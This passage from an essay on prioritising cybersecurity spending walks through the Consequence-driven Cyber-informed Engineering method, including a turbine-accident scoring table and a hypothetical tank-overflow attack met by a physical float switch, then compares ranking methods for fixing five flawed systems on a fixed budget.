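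*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) demonstrates the scoring on a real accident. A power interruption at a new plant knocked out the control system, and neither of two backup oil pumps started. A steam turbine lost its lubricating oil while still turning. The accident cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income.

| Criterion | Weight | Points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
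| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Length of the outage | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the system after repair | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 38 out of 70 (54%) |

No row covers how likely the event is, so cheaper attacks do not change the score. But the weights can produce strange rankings. An event that might kill several people but scores 1 on everything else gets 22 points, or 31 per cent, well below the turbine accident, which put only staff on the site at risk. Even if the safety weight is raised to 3, the usual maximum, the deadly event scores 36 per cent and the turbine accident 52 per cent. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to change the criteria and weights when the results seem unhelpful. A simple remedy would be to keep every potentially fatal event on the list, whatever its total.

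To illustrate the remaining phases, suppose the team at a chemical plant decides that an overflowing storage tank would be one of its worst events. A small industrial computer controls the pump that fills the tank.

In the second phase, the team collects information on how the tank's controller, pump and level sensor connect, who maintains them and which suppliers have access. This information would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to agree on who may see it before collecting it.

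In the third phase, the team plans the attack. The attacker might change the controller's program so that the pump keeps running while the operators' screen shows a normal level. The attacker would need the controller's model number, the wiring diagram and a way to load the new program. The team records where an attacker could most easily get each of these, then watches for anyone trying to get them.

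In the fourth phase, the team looks for a way to make the event impossible. Freeman and colleagues suggest putting a separate float switch in the tank. If the liquid rises too far, the switch physically cuts the pump's power. Even an attacker who controlled every computer on the site could not make the tank overflow without going there and tampering with the switch. If no such fix exists, the team tries to detect the attack earlier, contain it or recover from it faster.

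The team has to consider likelihood again when choosing between fixes. Freeman and colleagues suggest asking whether attackers have used a technique before and how difficult the attack would be. AI can make both judgements out of date. Their other two criteria, whether a fix makes the event impossible and how well it works, do not depend on how easy the attack is.

CCE began in 2016 with $300,000 from the laboratory and has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. Over that time, according to Oberhaus, researchers carried out more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence sites. That is roughly $1.1 million per engagement, although the money also paid for developing the method, and the utilities had their own costs. Float switches are cheap, but skilled engineers need a long time to work out where to put them.

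The best evidence for the method is how much it can narrow the problem. At one natural gas company, a team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and finished with a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. The electricity company Florida Power and Light changed how it ran its digital systems after an early trial. Both accounts come from the laboratory itself, and neither includes a count of attacks prevented, which would be hard to produce because destructive attacks on utilities are rare. Engineers can still test individual protections directly, for example by raising the float on a float switch.

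Damage from stolen information is harder to limit, because an office can't take back a patient's records once a thief has copied them. It can still limit some other losses. Backups that attackers cannot reach reduce the harm from ransomware, and a bank limit of £100,000 a day on payments to new recipients would cap how much an impostor on a video call could steal each day until somebody noticed.

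### When the budget forces a choice

These measures all cost money, so a defender still has to rank them. But the defender can rank them by harm, exposure or the cost of repair, all of which describe the defender's own systems and are easier to check than an attacker's plans.

Suppose a firm has five flawed systems and eight days of staff time.

| System | Can outsiders reach it? | Harm from a break-in | Days to fix |
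|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | No | £2 million | 8 |
| Customer portal | Yes | £1 million | 5 |
| Booking page | Yes | £300,000 | 2 |
| Old file server that nobody uses | Yes | £400,000 | 1 |
| Website for a past event | Yes | £50,000 | 4 |

The results depend on whether the attackers are outside the network or already inside it. From outside, they have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each reachable system and a 5 per cent chance of breaking into the payroll server. From inside, they have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each system. The table shows the average loss that each ranking method prevents.

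| Ranking | What gets fixed | Attackers outside | Intruder inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm first | Payroll | £100,000 | £1 million |
| Cheapest repair first | File server, booking page, event website | £375,000 | £375,000 |
| Reachable systems only, most harm per day of work first | File server, portal, booking page | £850,000 | £850,000 |

Ranking by exposure alone would not be enough, because it gives no reason to fix the portal before the event website. Fixing the website first would leave too little time for the portal and cut the loss prevented to £375,000. Ranking by cost alone helps clear a backlog, and the old file server rightly ranks high because the firm can simply turn it off. But this ranking delays expensive repairs, however important they are.

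Ranking by exposure, harm and cost combined works best against outsiders. The order stays the same if the chance of a break-in rises from 50 to 90 per cent for every reachable system, so saturation does not affect it. Ranking by harm works better against an intruder already inside the network, which is why CCE suits a power station whose most dangerous equipment is deep inside its network. But this result depends on the harm estimates. If a break-in at the payroll server would cost less than £1.7 million, the combined ranking would be better in both cases.

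The firm can choose between the two rankings without knowing who its attackers are. It can give a tester an ordinary employee's login and see whether the tester can reach the payroll server.
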